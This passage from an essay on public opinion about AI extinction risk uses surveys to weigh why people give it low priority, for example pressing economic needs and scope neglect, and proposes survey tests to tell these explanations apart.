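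More pressing needs probably explain much of the gap. Sixty-one percent of Americans told Blue Rose Research in December 2025 that their life had become less affordable over the past year. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war ranked highest in Gallup's October survey.

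Urgency can't be the whole explanation, because Coleman and colleagues' participants ranked car crashes below extinction, even though crashes kill people every day and nearly everyone has seen one. Hardship also doesn't seem to stop people worrying about AI. In a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people on lower incomes were more concerned than others about AI's negative effects, though this doesn't mean they gave AI a higher priority.

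Less evidence supports the idea that people relax because they trust someone else to deal with the problem. Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and most Americans worry that the government has no plan even for job losses. People may still overestimate how much others are already doing. The median estimate among Coleman and colleagues' American participants was that the world spent 2 percent of its income on reducing extinction risks, or about two trillion dollars a year. That is far too high unless it includes much of the spending on defence or clean energy. Participants still thought the world should spend more, and their median answer for the right amount was 11 percent.

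These explanations could all be partly true, and the existing surveys can't separate them. Most of the following tests would need only a few extra survey questions, but no one seems to have published any of them for AI extinction risk.

| Explanation | Possible test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Absurdity felt but not stated | Ask people to suppose that AI and nuclear war are equally likely to kill everyone by the same date, and equally preventable, then to rank them | AI still ranks well below nuclear war |
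| Distance in time | Ask those who expect extinction when they expect it | Those who say within ten years give AI a much higher priority |
| Powerlessness | Tell a random half of the sample about a law that could reduce the risk and a vote that could decide it | That half gives AI a higher priority |
| More pressing needs | Interview the same people again as their finances change | AI rises on their list when money is less tight |
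| Trust that others will act | Tell a random half how little governments spend on the problem | That half gives AI a higher priority |

### Is a low priority a mistake?

A person can expect extinction and reasonably put something else first, because a problem's priority depends on how much attention would reduce it as well as on how bad it is. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, but that no law would lower it below 49.9 percent. Even that small reduction would save eight million lives on average, but the voter may have no confidence in so precise an estimate while being sure that a clinic would help the neighbours. Almost all of Coleman and colleagues' first American group thought humanity could reduce the risk "at least slightly", but the researchers did not ask by how much.

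Some people also think that relieving suffering now matters more than protecting the future, which is a moral position rather than a factual error. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine this view closely and that it could explain part of their results.

The required likelihoods are harder to defend. A participant who gave the American median of 30 percent would put some other problem first even if the chance of extinction this century were 29 percent, or more than two billion expected deaths. Doubts about prevention could justify this, but most participants in the March 2023 study agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk. A more likely reason is scope neglect, the tendency for people's concern to grow much more slowly than the number of deaths. The city experiment fits this, since comparing one million deaths with eight billion only halved the median required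 likelihood.

Scope neglect is a different error from absurdity bias. Absurdity bias should have pushed these participants' estimates close to zero, but they typically put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. They were also judging extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, which few people find strange. Whatever made them rank extinction low could also make them rank a familiar danger low.

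The quarter of voters in The Argument's poll are a harder case, because they called extinction from AI "likely" rather than just possible. If they meant a more than even chance within their own lifetimes, leaving AI out of their top two priorities is hard to justify unless they thought voting could not help. If they meant some distant century, or chose "likely" for a danger they would put at 5 percent, they may not have been inconsistent.
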